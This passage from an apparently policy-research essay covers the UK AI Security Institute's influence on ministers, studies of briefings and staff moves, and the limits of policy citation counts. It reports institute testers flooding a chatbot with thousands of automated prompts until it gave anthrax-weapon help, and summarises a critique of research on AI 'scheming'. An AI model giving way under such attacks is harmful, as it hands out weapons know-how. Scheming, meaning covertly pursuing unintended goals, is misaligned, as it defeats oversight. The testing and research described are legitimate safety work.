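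People could support testing without agreeing about AI's future. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, welcomed the institute in 2023 because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field full of "wild speculations". A government that shared his view could have hired many of the same engineers to run many of the same tests.

### How results reached ministers

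Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the institute had direct access to both from the start. Irving was advising officials within days of arriving, when he helped to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave, Irving says his broader advice covered everything from statistics to "timelines and AI trajectories". This is unusually direct evidence that a specialist's expectations about the future reached the people around him in government, though he did not say which officials heard them or what they did as a result.

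In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, appointed Leung as his AI adviser, replacing the investor Matt Clifford. She reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She could now oversee a test of a new model and explain the result to the prime minister herself, without anyone writing a report.

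That arrangement is efficient, but outsiders can see very little of it. It also leaves one person to judge how much attention her own organisation's findings deserve. Starmer's priorities seem to have strongly influenced her work for him, judging by what is known of it. The government asked her to help "unlock the benefits" of AI as well as to prepare for its effects. When she stepped down from both full-time roles in September 2026, for personal reasons, the AI minister praised her for building the institute, but also for an agreement with Ukraine and for new data-centre zones. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also records that she would keep advising the government on AI security.

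When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it. The institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The reporter also watched four staff members try to get a chatbot's help in making an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

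Irving thinks a government's name also helps other people's research get a hearing. When institute staff visited another government with a package that included work by METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, officials listened more than they would have to METR alone. In his words, "sometimes governments only listen to governments". If he is right, a document's influence depends partly on who presents it.

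### Measured trends as a new kind of document

The institute's researchers also write documents that other officials can read. Their first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. It showed that AI models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The researchers also found that the length of cyber task models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026.

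A trend like this describes the past, and becomes a forecast only when someone extends it. The forecast then depends heavily on which of the two rates is used. Suppose a model can now do tasks that take an expert one hour. If that length doubles every eight months, models would manage eight-hour tasks in two years. If it doubles every five months, they would manage tasks of about 28 hours. Both figures could be too high if progress slows, or if long tasks are hard for reasons the tests do not capture.

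Officials who use the trend are relying on both a document and the people who produced it. Without the hires, the government would probably have had no such series of its own and would have relied more on figures from AI companies. Hogarth's team warned in 2023 against letting companies mark "their own homework", and Sunak was still using the same expression in 2026. Either could have picked up the phrase from the other, and it is common in Britain.

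### The change of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The new remit emphasised national security and crime and dropped subjects such as bias and freedom of speech, a change criticised by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Kyle announced the change at a security conference in Munich, three days after JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit. American opinion may have influenced Kyle, but he made the decision as the minister responsible.

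The remit then influenced staffing more than staff expectations influenced the remit. That July the institute advertised for someone to lead work on criminal misuse and for an engineer to test how AI agents could assist criminals. As in Representative Nathaniel Moran's office, the search for specialists followed the policy.

The new name changed less than it seemed to. The first published tests had not covered bias. Research on how AI systems influence people continued, as did work on alignment and control, which can be described as security about as easily as safety. Kyle said at the time that the institute's work would not change. The researchers may have protected their agenda, or the government may never have wanted to drop it.

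The institute's staff also face limits from outside it, which more hiring would not remove. The institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but accept that this would need "a conscious political decision".

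### An argument about scheming

People who explain the institute through its hiring also tend to assume that those hired agree with one another. In July 2025 Summerfield and his co-authors, many of them colleagues at the institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a criticism of research on AI "scheming". An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

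Summerfield and his co-authors compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had lived closely with their animals and came to interpret the animals' signs as sentences. Later analysis suggested that many of the signs were responses to prompts from the trainers. The paper described similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked a control condition to show whether a model behaved differently without the supposed motive, and used words such as "intend" and "pretend" to describe model outputs without a theory to justify them. Summerfield and his co-authors did not rule out scheming, and they asked for better experiments.

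They also noted that many of the studies came from a small, overlapping set of authors, in a close-knit community whose members had argued that human-level AI could be near. They warned that such a group risked finding what it expected to find. Critics have much the same worry about forecasters who join governments, but this warning came from inside a government institute, and from one of its research directors.

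The paper is a reason not to infer what members of the institute believe from their working there. It is weaker evidence against the idea that recruits shape an agenda. Irving's area of research grew despite the criticism, and Summerfield's teams kept running large, controlled experiments on persuasion. Each man seems to have influenced the work closest to his own expertise. Irving has said that there is wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI, and he has accused safety researchers inside companies of "a dose of groupthink".

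### New directors and a letter to the prime minister

Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in the autumn of 2025, replacing Oliver Ilott, the civil servant who had run the institute since it was a taskforce. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presented the appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security, while MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* presented it as a step away from safety. Beaumont told Transformer that nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that the institute had to "resist false certainty".

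The institute's record under him does not support MLex's reading. Funding for alignment research had begun before he came and grew during his tenure, and the institute kept autonomy and control on its list of subjects. But he was in charge for less than a year, and a new director inherits projects and staff, so an effect on priorities could have taken longer to appear.

De Zoete succeeded Beaumont in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). De Zoete had been digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, and a Conservative special adviser (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), yet he got the post under Labour. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had been head of safety in the original taskforce and then ran the institute's research unit (official biography, *Nate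 Burnikell*). With two of the institute's founders in charge, a sharp break in priorities was unlikely.

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The next day, Burnham read the conclusion of their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to a committee of MPs. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated the forecast with its stated uncertainty, whereas the Commission's 2025 line about human reasoning lost its authors' doubts when a politician repeated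 it.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) credits his warning to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The previous week, a cyberattack that officials suspected was AI-assisted had also forced services at the work and pensions department offline. The Budget had already put another £500 million into AI testing and cyber defence. Downing Street may even have wanted the letter to support a speech Burnham had decided to give.

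Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, and that it took both the attack and the letter to engage him. Leung advised him for roughly his first two months as prime minister. If the commentators are right, having a specialist from the institute in Downing Street was not enough to make AI a priority, although she may have prepared him to take the later warning seriously.

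By the time of the letter, Irving had left and Leung had given up her full-time posts. Their former colleagues presumably supplied much of the evidence, but the forecast's two signatories were known for their work in government and had never worked at an AI lab.

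## What have studies outside AI measured about briefings and staff moves?

Britain's turn towards AI risk in late 2026 followed a change of prime minister, a cyberattack and a letter from a government institute, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter. Researchers in other fields have had clearer evidence. Some briefed a random selection of officials and compared them with officials who had no briefing. Others tracked thousands of congressional aides as they moved between offices. Their results roughly show how much a briefing or a new colleague can change, and how easily an outsider can overestimate that effect.

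### Briefing Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether Brazilian mayors would change a policy if told what research had found. These mayors are good subjects for an experiment because each one runs a local government with power over primary schools, preventive health care and local taxes.

In late 2016 the national confederation of municipalities held a convention for mayors who were about to start their terms. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials of such letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and gave each mayor a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials, usually in the finance department, whether their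 town sent reminders.

About 38% of the invited mayors came. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities used reminders. For the mayors who attended, the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. The gap between all invited mayors and the rest must have been only about four points, because most of those invited went to something else. With some 1,470 municipalities in the follow-up survey, a gap of two points could easily arise by chance, so the true effect of attending may be well below or above 10 points.

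It is also unclear what persuaded the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, although a third of towns already used them. The session may have made mayors think harder about unpaid taxes in general, but it did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation presented without evidence might have worked as well. The mayors also trusted the organisation that invited them, and the same slides from a stranger might have had less effect.

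A separate experiment measured beliefs more closely by asking 764 officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give them up to see the result of a real evaluation. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved about a third of the way from their original estimate towards it, though around a quarter did not move at all. They were no more willing to accept results that confirmed what they already thought than results that contradicted it.

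The officials were less good at judging how much evidence lay behind a result. One study in Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. By the standard rule for combining evidence, the officials should have given it nearly 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it less than twice as much. All this happened within minutes on a tablet, so the experiment can't show how long the new beliefs lasted.

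### Why cities drop ideas that work

The mayors heard about trials that other governments had run. A city that has run its own trial should find it easier to act on the result, since its staff have already designed the policy and cleared it with the lawyers. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up on 73 trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. They spent a year contacting every department involved to find out whether it had gone on using the version it had tested.

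City departments had adopted the idea in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Departments adopted 30% of the ideas that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. They adopted 38% of the ideas in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials that difference could be chance.

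Whether the city had been sending the letter before the trial mattered much more. Cities kept the improved wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they were already sending the letter, but kept the new letter in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial had introduced one. After the researchers allowed for differences between cities and trials, the gap was 60 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, so the plausible range runs from about 30 to 90. The 118 people they had asked to predict the results, mostly academics and staff of similar units, expected a gap of 11 points on average.

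DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. Changing the wording of a bill that already goes out every month takes little effort, whereas someone has to decide to send a new letter and find the staff to do it. When asked what would help most, city employees chose a decision-maker who treated the change as a priority, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

The weakness of this study is that chance did not determine which letters already existed. Cities may have been writing to people about the problems they cared about most, and would have adopted improvements to those letters anyway. The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities are run can't explain it. But some departments may still have cared more than others.

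The researchers also recorded whether anyone who had worked on each trial was still in the department. Cities adopted the idea 33% of the time when someone was, and 19% of the time when everyone had left. If staff turnover made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up about one time in eight, so the evidence is weak. An effect is plausible, though, because every city received a written report of its trial, and the report was probably more useful where someone remembered why it mattered.

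### When a briefing spreads to the next office

An official can also be influenced by a briefing that only a colleague attended. Adam Zelizer tested this in two field experiments in a US state legislature (*Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, 2019). He randomly chose legislators to receive policy briefings, then looked for effects on their office neighbours as well. Because chance also determined which legislators had a briefed neighbour, any difference between them and other legislators could not be explained by neighbours having always thought alike.

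Zelizer reported evidence that legislators took cues from colleagues who had been briefed. Legislators have to form a view on far more bills than they can study, and asking a colleague is quicker than reading a report.

Such spread makes the effect of a briefing easy to underestimate. Suppose 20% of legislators would support a bill without any briefing, 30% would if they were briefed, and 24% would if only a neighbour was briefed. A researcher who compares briefed legislators with their unbriefed neighbours will find an effect of six percentage points. The true effect on the briefed legislators is ten points, and the comparison also misses the four-point effect on their neighbours.

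Both of Zelizer's experiments took place in one legislature, where members work near each other and deal with the same bills. A briefing may spread less in a ministry where staff in different departments rarely talk to each other.

### Homophily in the boardinghouses

Without a lottery, it is hard to tell whether colleagues influence each other, because they have often chosen each other, and similar people tend to associate, which social scientists call homophily. For example, two members of Congress who share a house might vote the same way 80% of the time, when the average pair agrees 60% of the time. If the two already agreed on 70% of votes before they moved in, living together can explain at most half of the 20-point difference.

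In the early nineteenth century, members of Congress often lived together in Washington boardinghouses, and several earlier studies found that housemates influenced each other's votes. Minozzi and Caldeira (2021), in *Congress and Community*, examined House members' addresses from 1801 to 1861, a much longer period than earlier researchers had covered. They found that members tended to live with colleagues who had similar politics, and that housemates whose politics diverged were more likely to move apart. Both tendencies make housemates look more influential than they are, because pairs who disagree are less likely to form or last.

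Minozzi and Caldeira then weighted the data to correct for the ways housemates differed from other pairs. Living together still increased agreement, but only half as much as earlier studies had reported. The effect was larger when one of the pair was new to Congress.

Weighting can correct only for measured similarities, so the study also looked at members who died in office. A death separates housemates for reasons that usually have nothing to do with politics. After a death, the survivors moved further from the dead member's political position, which suggests that living with him had caused some of the earlier similarity.

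How much homophily inflates estimates of influence depends on how carefully people choose their company, so the same halving can't be assumed in other studies. A congressional aide looking for a job with a like-minded member may choose more carefully than a congressman who needed a room.

### House offices that share senior staff

When Barack Obama entered the Senate, he hired Pete Rouse, who had been chief of staff to the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle. Rouse knew how the Senate worked and helped him build relationships with influential senators. Montgomery and Nyhan, in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, use this case to illustrate how a senior aide might make a new employer more like the old one.

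They tested the idea on employment records from seven Congresses, from 1997 to the start of 2011. They treated two House members as linked if the same aide had worked for both within the current Congress or the two before it. They then checked whether linked members were more alike in their voting records and "legislative effectiveness" than their party, seniority, committee posts and other characteristics would predict. The effectiveness score is based on how many bills a member sponsors, how important the bills are and how far they get.

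The figures below give the predicted rise in a member's score when the average score of linked members rises by one point. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

| Aides who link the offices | Legislative effectiveness | Voting record |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff only | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) |
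| Senior and policy staff | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |
| Lower-level staff (placebo) | −0.016 (−0.070 to 0.027) | 0.006 (−0.016 to 0.067) |
| Senior staff who moved later (placebo) | 0.027 (−0.033 to 0.071) | Not tested |

Two of the four main results are reliably above zero, but both are small. The average effectiveness score is about 1, so a member whose linked colleagues were twice as effective as average would score about 0.04 higher. Montgomery and Nyhan suggest that senior staff affect how well an office advances its bills because they negotiate with other offices, while policy staff affect votes because they advise on hundreds of them. This is plausible, but they had no firm prediction about which staff would matter and came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

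The two placebo tests check whether homophily explains the main results. One uses junior staff, who probably also choose like-minded employers but have little influence on bills or votes. The other uses aides who had not yet moved, and so could not have made the two offices alike. If homophily were the explanation, both tests should show links similar to the main results. None of the placebo estimates is reliably above zero, which is some evidence against homophily. But the range for aides who moved later includes the main estimate of 0.043, so that test cannot rule homophily out.

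The results for single Congresses are weaker evidence that staff moves make offices more alike. The link through senior staff was strongest in 2003–04, at 0.193, but offices that would exchange a senior aide only later were already just as alike in that Congress, at 0.215. Montgomery and Nyhan say that influence and homophily, the tendency of similar offices to share staff, probably both play a part.

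Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy staff in the study worked for members of both parties, so the study can't show what happens when an aide joins an office that disagrees with her. People who worry about unelected influence have this case most in mind.

### How a mover design works

Researchers using a mover design estimate a person's contribution from the changes in the office she leaves and the office she joins. Suppose office A introduces 20 bills a quarter and office B introduces 10. After one staffer moves from A to B, A introduces 16 and B introduces 14. A has lost four bills and B has gained four, so she seems to contribute about four bills a quarter. She therefore accounted for four of the ten bills by which A used to lead, and the Representative and everyone else who stayed accounted for the other six.

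The move might have coincided with another change. If office B's Representative took over a committee that quarter, the staffer would get credit for bills that came from his new job. But if hundreds of staffers move at different times, such coincidences will mostly cancel out. Researchers can also check the quarters before each move. If office B had been producing more bills for a year before the staffer arrived, her arrival could not have started the increase.

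In the working paper *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, Kao and Ji (2025) applied this method to the US House, where payroll records show who worked in which office. About 2,800 aides changed offices between 2016 and 2022. Each office can employ up to 18 full-time aides, and nobody records who drafted which bill, so Kao and Ji estimated everyone's contribution at once by looking for the values that best fitted every office's output in every quarter.

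In Kao and Ji's main statistical model, staff accounted for 37% of the difference in bills between high-output and low-output offices. The 95% interval was 34% to 41%, but it understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if the model were right. A simpler method gave 49%, and adding aides who never changed offices raised the main estimate to about 65%. Kao and Ji also tried to isolate moves with outside causes, such as a boss's election defeat. This gave 85.5%, but the errors were so large that they use it only as a rough check. Staff clearly affect how many bills an office produces, but they could account for a third of the difference between offices or well over half.

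An aide's effect appeared in the quarter she arrived, lasted as long as she stayed, and disappeared from her old office as soon as she left. This seems to conflict with Montgomery and Nyhan's assumption that aides have a lasting effect on former employers. Both could still be right, because an office may keep voting a certain way after an aide leaves even if it stops producing the extra bills. Her old and new offices may also stay alike because she keeps in touch with her former colleagues.

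Individual people and posts differ widely from these averages. The typical aide adds almost nothing to the number of bills, since most aides handle letters, the press or the diary, but a handful add as much as a Representative. The same person produces three or four times as much in most legislative jobs as in a job outside legislation. An aide promoted to chief of staff produces less than she would in an ordinary non-legislative job, probably because she has an office to run. She may gain other kinds of influence that a count of bills doesn't measure.

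Counting bills also doesn't measure their content. For bills that reached a vote, Kao and Ji estimated each office's political position. Representatives explained about 70% of the differences between offices on the usual left–right scale, and staff explained about 80% on a second scale, which captures less partisan questions. These figures assume that people who contribute more to the number of bills also have more say over their content, but a Representative might well leave the drafting to an aide and keep control of the politics.

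Aides do not move at random either. Former aides told the researchers that most people change offices to get promoted, and the offices' output showed no unusual trend before the moves. The lack of a trend rules out slow changes within an office, but a Representative may suddenly decide to write more bills and hire an aide to draft them, much as Nathaniel Moran decided to recruit an AI specialist. The new aide would then get the credit for the Representative's decision. She would also get the credit if a lobbyist followed her to the new office with a draft bill.

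### Judges who studied economics

Studies of people who change jobs measure what those people bring with them, including their skill and contacts. *Ideas Have Consequences*, by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, instead examines people who learn something new while staying in the same job. It studies US federal judges who attended a short economics course founded by the law professor Henry Manne in the 1970s. The course taught judges to think about legal rules in terms of incentives and costs.

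"Ideas Have Consequences" compared US federal judges' work before and after they attended the Manne economics course with that of colleagues who had not attended. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so these changes don't simply reflect different cases.

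The main doubt is that judges chose whether to take the course. Those who had always distrusted regulators were probably more likely to want it. Comparing each judge's decisions before and after the course deals with that, but not with the possibility that some judges were already changing their minds and chose the course for that reason. Even so, this is the closest parallel among these studies to the AI courses for congressional and agency staff, because it shows how training might change the decisions of people already in their jobs.

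### What carries over to AI forecasts

Getting officials to listen is likely to be at least as hard for forecasters as it was in Brazil, where most mayors skipped a session on raising more tax even though they had a personal invitation and were already at the convention. Officials who do listen may change their minds only partly. If someone who expected human-level AI in 2050 read a forecast of 2030 and reacted as the Brazilian officials did to trial results, she would then expect it in about 2043. But the Brazilian officials were reacting to measured results, and a sensible reader might give a forecast less weight, or none.

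The officials' poor sense of sample size is more worrying. Officials who give a small study more than half the weight of one 11 times as large may also fail to distinguish a forecast based on years of data from one based on a single expert's hunch.

The experience of the US cities suggests that a forecast will have more effect where officials can use it in work they already do. A ministry that revises its risk assessment every year can easily change a date in it. A forecast that calls for a new agency needs someone senior to push for it, and it may lead to no action even if everyone who reads it is convinced.

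The results on staff are harder to apply. Kao and Ji's finding about less partisan questions suggests that aides could have considerable influence over AI policy while the parties have no settled positions on it. But their 37% figure covers everything an aide brings to the office. An energetic aide with no opinion about AI's future might produce more AI bills than a tired one who expects human-level systems in two years. To measure the effect of expectations about AI, a researcher would need to compare aides whose expectations differ but who are otherwise similar.

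The largest difference between these studies and the AI case is in what counts as acting on the information. A mayor who believed the evidence on reminder letters had one obvious thing to do, and a researcher could phone the town hall to check whether he had done it. Votes and rulings are more contentious, but there are thousands of them and researchers can sort them by direction. Officials who accept the same AI forecast may want opposite policies, so a study that counted only new safety rules would miss the forecast's effect on officials who responded by trying to outpace China.

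## What do citation counts record, and what do they miss?

It is hard to check whether an AI forecast influenced a ministry, so people who want evidence of influence often count policy citations, which are references in policy documents to papers, reports or other policy documents. Counting them is easy, and universities and research funders already do it. But the count includes a forecast only if someone cites it in a policy document, the document is public, and software identifies the cited source. A forecast can influence a policy without meeting any of these conditions.

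### How Overton finds a reference

Overton, a British company, runs what it describes as the world's largest index of policy documents. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a June 2025 copy of the index in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*. The copy held about 17.5 million documents from governments, intergovernmental bodies such as the World Bank, think tanks and a few other sources.

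Few policy documents have a tidy bibliography, so Overton's software has to search the whole text. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* describes the steps. The software splits a document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores each one for signs of a reference, such as italics, an author's name, a journal title or "et al." If the score is high enough, it tries to extract the title, year and source. It then searches Overton's own index for policy documents and Crossref for scholarly work. Crossref is a registry in which publishers list their articles and give each one a permanent identifier called a DOI. The software accepts only results that closely resemble the original paragraph.

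A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real references, and Overton would rather miss some real references than add false ones. For scholarly references, it aims to get at least 98% of its matches right and to find at least 80% of the references in the documents. If it just met both targets on a set of documents with 1,000 such references, it would find 800 of them and add about 16 false ones. Overton reports finding over 95% of the references to journal articles in most English-language sources.

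These are the company's own figures, and it lists some kinds of reference that are hard to match correctly. One is a citation to a series of reports that share a title, which is sometimes credited to the wrong edition. The *International AI Safety Report* is such a series, so a count for its 2025 edition could include references to the 2026 one.

### Which documents contain references?

Most policy documents cite nothing that Overton can detect. Murat and colleagues found that 7.7% of documents had at least one scholarly reference and 10.6% had at least one reference to another policy document. Governments published 86% of the documents, but only 4.7% of government documents had a scholarly reference, compared with 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. By these figures, think tanks published 6% of the documents but about 24% of those with a scholarly reference.

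Murat and colleagues suggest that the government figure may be low because officials make little use of research, because they use it without citing it, or because Overton's software misses references in languages such as Japanese and Chinese. Another reason is that, as Szomszor and Adie (2022) point out in *Overton*, the index includes many documents in which nobody would expect a reference, such as statistical reports and records of proceedings. In their earlier and smaller copy of the index, 4.4% of files had ten or more scholarly references, and those files held 89% of all the scholarly references. A citation count therefore mostly reflects the habits of a small group of authors who write long, well-referenced reports.

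Suppose a forecast persuades a think-tank analyst and a civil servant equally, and each writes a paper that depends on it. If both follow their employers' citation habits, the analyst is between six and seven times as likely to cite any scholarly work. Judged by citation counts, the forecast will then appear to have persuaded think tanks but not the government.

Citation rates also vary by subject. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019 against Overton's index. Policy documents had cited 12.3% of those in the social sciences and humanities, but 0.9% of those in mathematics and computer science. A handful of citations would therefore be more unusual for a computer scientist's forecast than for an economist's.

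### Websites, forum posts and preprints

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are not journal articles. *AI 2027* is a website, and Paul Christiano published his probabilities of catastrophe in an online post. If a government report cites either of them, Overton's software may recognise the reference, but it won't find an entry for a web page in Crossref. Overton can count the citation only if it has indexed the forecast as a policy document, which depends on whether it treats the publisher as a policy source. It is likely to treat a large think tank such as RAND as one, but not a personal blog. A forecast's citation count could therefore depend on who published it, even if its readers were the same.

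AI researchers mostly post their preprints, which are papers shared online without peer review, on arXiv, the largest preprint server. Van Eck and Waltman note in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* that arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, not Crossref. The method that Overton described in February 2024 could not match a paper that existed only on arXiv unless Overton had also indexed it as a policy document. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that Ben Buchanan called the strongest technical signal behind his outlook came out on arXiv and not in a journal, so a policy paper that cited it may have added nothing to its citation count.

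Economists have an advantage here because many of them use SSRN, a server that does register with Crossref. A jobs forecast posted on SSRN could collect citations, while an AI capabilities forecast posted on arXiv could not.

The gap is smaller than it first appears, because many arXiv papers are later published in a journal or conference volume. COMET (2025), a project to improve publication records, linked 738,474 arXiv preprints to published versions. A reference to the preprint might well match the published version if the title is the same. The gap may also have closed since 2024. Overton now describes OpenAlex, a free research database that lists arXiv papers, as a key source of its publication data, although its account of the arrangement does not mention preprints. Anyone counting citations to an arXiv forecast should first find a policy document that cites an arXiv-only paper and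 check whether Overton has recorded the citation.

Citations also come slowly. In the study by Fang and colleagues, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 by June 2020, but only 0.8% of those from 2019. Szomszor and Adie found that the average scholarly work cited in a policy document was about ten years old. This delay matters more for a short-range forecast than for a vaccine study, because a 2025 forecast about 2027 could have its whole effect on policy, or prove wrong, before most of its citations appear. Some of the later citations may come from authors explaining why the forecast failed.

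### Obesity policy in New South Wales

Overton can count references only in the documents it has. In *Does citation matter?* (2018), Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues looked at what such an index would miss. They tried to collect every document on childhood obesity policy that the government of New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015, and read the 86 they found.

Newson and colleagues had to request 24 of the 86 documents, or 28%, from the state's health ministry because they were not public. Of the 86 documents, 63% contained references of some kind and 47% cited research on obesity. Only 27 cited peer-reviewed obesity research, and six of those were not public. Even a perfect search of public websites would therefore have found citations to peer-reviewed obesity research in just 21 documents. Newson and colleagues also left out cabinet briefings and the minutes of internal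 meetings, which were probably confidential. An adviser would be most likely to tell a minister about a forecast in papers of that kind.

The documents often used research without citing it. One document inviting companies to bid for a parenting programme mentioned promising results from randomised trials in the state but did not identify the trials. Others cited a review the ministry had commissioned but not the studies it covered. Some mentioned consultations with researchers but cited none of their work.

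Citations without visible influence were common too. Policy writers mostly cited research to support an argument or a choice, and Newson and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the research had helped them reach that choice. One plan described a programme that the state had adapted from an existing one, then cited a 1988 study to support the general point that parents should be involved. Policy documents kept citing the same few papers on the harms of obesity instead of similar ones, perhaps because earlier documents had cited them. AI forecasts could easily gain citations in this way, because an official who needs a sentence on how soon human-level AI might arrive can copy one from an earlier document, along with its footnote.

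The study covers one subject in one state, and a single researcher classified all the references. AI policy documents may have better or worse references. Newson and colleagues thought citations might be a better guide to influence in clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition and have to set out their evidence.

### Credit in the text and credit in the notes

In *From Evidence to Impact* (2026), Distel, Grimpe and Poetz used software to compare the research that diabetes guidelines credited in their text with the research they formally cited. A hidden citation credits a study in the text without a formal reference. A token citation is a formal reference to a study that the text does not credit. Both were pervasive, even though guideline writers have more reason than most officials to keep careful references.

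Using expert ratings and scholarly citations, Distel and colleagues found that hidden citations were associated with research that had more impact on patients and carers, while token citations were associated with research that had more impact on other scientists. If the same holds elsewhere, a formal count will favour work that is already famous among academics and undervalue work that people use. These associations don't show that leaving out a reference makes research more useful. Senior guideline writers told Distel's team that the choice of evidence also depended on practical demands, local conditions, politics within their organisations, and personal preferences for certain kinds of study.

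Politicians often use AI forecasts without formally citing them. Senator Josh Hawley attributed a range for future unemployment to "experts", and the figures matched Dario Amodei's, but a citation index based on names and titles would miss the reference. Ursula von der Leyen credited no one for a line about human-like AI in her budget speech, and a source was given only after campaigners asked for one.

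A report can also credit and discuss a source that did not influence its position. Bernie Sanders's committee staff discussed Amodei's statements in their report and quoted him in support of a 32-hour week, but Sanders had already proposed it. Software that compares the text with the notes can find references that nobody discusses, but it cannot detect whether an author held the same opinion before reading the source.

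### The case for counting

Citation counts are easier to check than interviews. A sceptic can open each citing document and see what it says, but cannot check a forecaster's claim that a minister's adviser liked the report. Two researchers who search the same copy of the index for the same title will get the same answer. Repeating a large study costs money, however, because Overton charges for access and its contract prevented Murat and colleagues from sharing their data. Because the software matches citations strictly, those it reports are very likely to exist.

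Szomszor and Adie offer the best evidence that citation counts reflect real influence on policy. British academics with public grants must report any such influence to their funders. Across about 67,700 projects, the number of these reports had a linear correlation of 0.42 with the number of Overton citations, which means that citations account for about 18% of the variation in reported influence. The correlation was higher for projects funded by the engineering council (0.66) and the medical council (0.63), and lower for those funded by the environmental council (0.22).

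Szomszor and Adie also compared citations with the grades that expert panels gave British universities in 2014 for the effects of their research outside academia. The two agreed moderately in economics (0.52), social work and social policy (0.47) and education (0.46), and less in computer science (0.30). They found no reliable relationship in law or politics. They tried three definitions of a highly cited paper, and these are the highest of the three results for each subject, which makes the agreement look stronger.

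Overton's owner paid for the study and Adie founded the company, which is a reason to want an independent repeat. Project size alone could also create some of the correlation with grant reports, because a project that produces 50 papers has more chances to attract citations and to report influence than one that produces two. The highest correlation for any subject was 0.98, in mechanical engineering, and a few very large projects could account for it. Academics' reports can also include policy citations they have found, so the two measures may partly count the same thing.

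Still, the agreement in economics and education is good evidence that citations carry some information about influence in fields where officials read and cite journal articles. It is weaker evidence for forecasts on websites. It also does not show how the influence happened, because research would get credit for a policy both on a funder's form and from an expert panel whether an official read the research or a former student brought it into the ministry.

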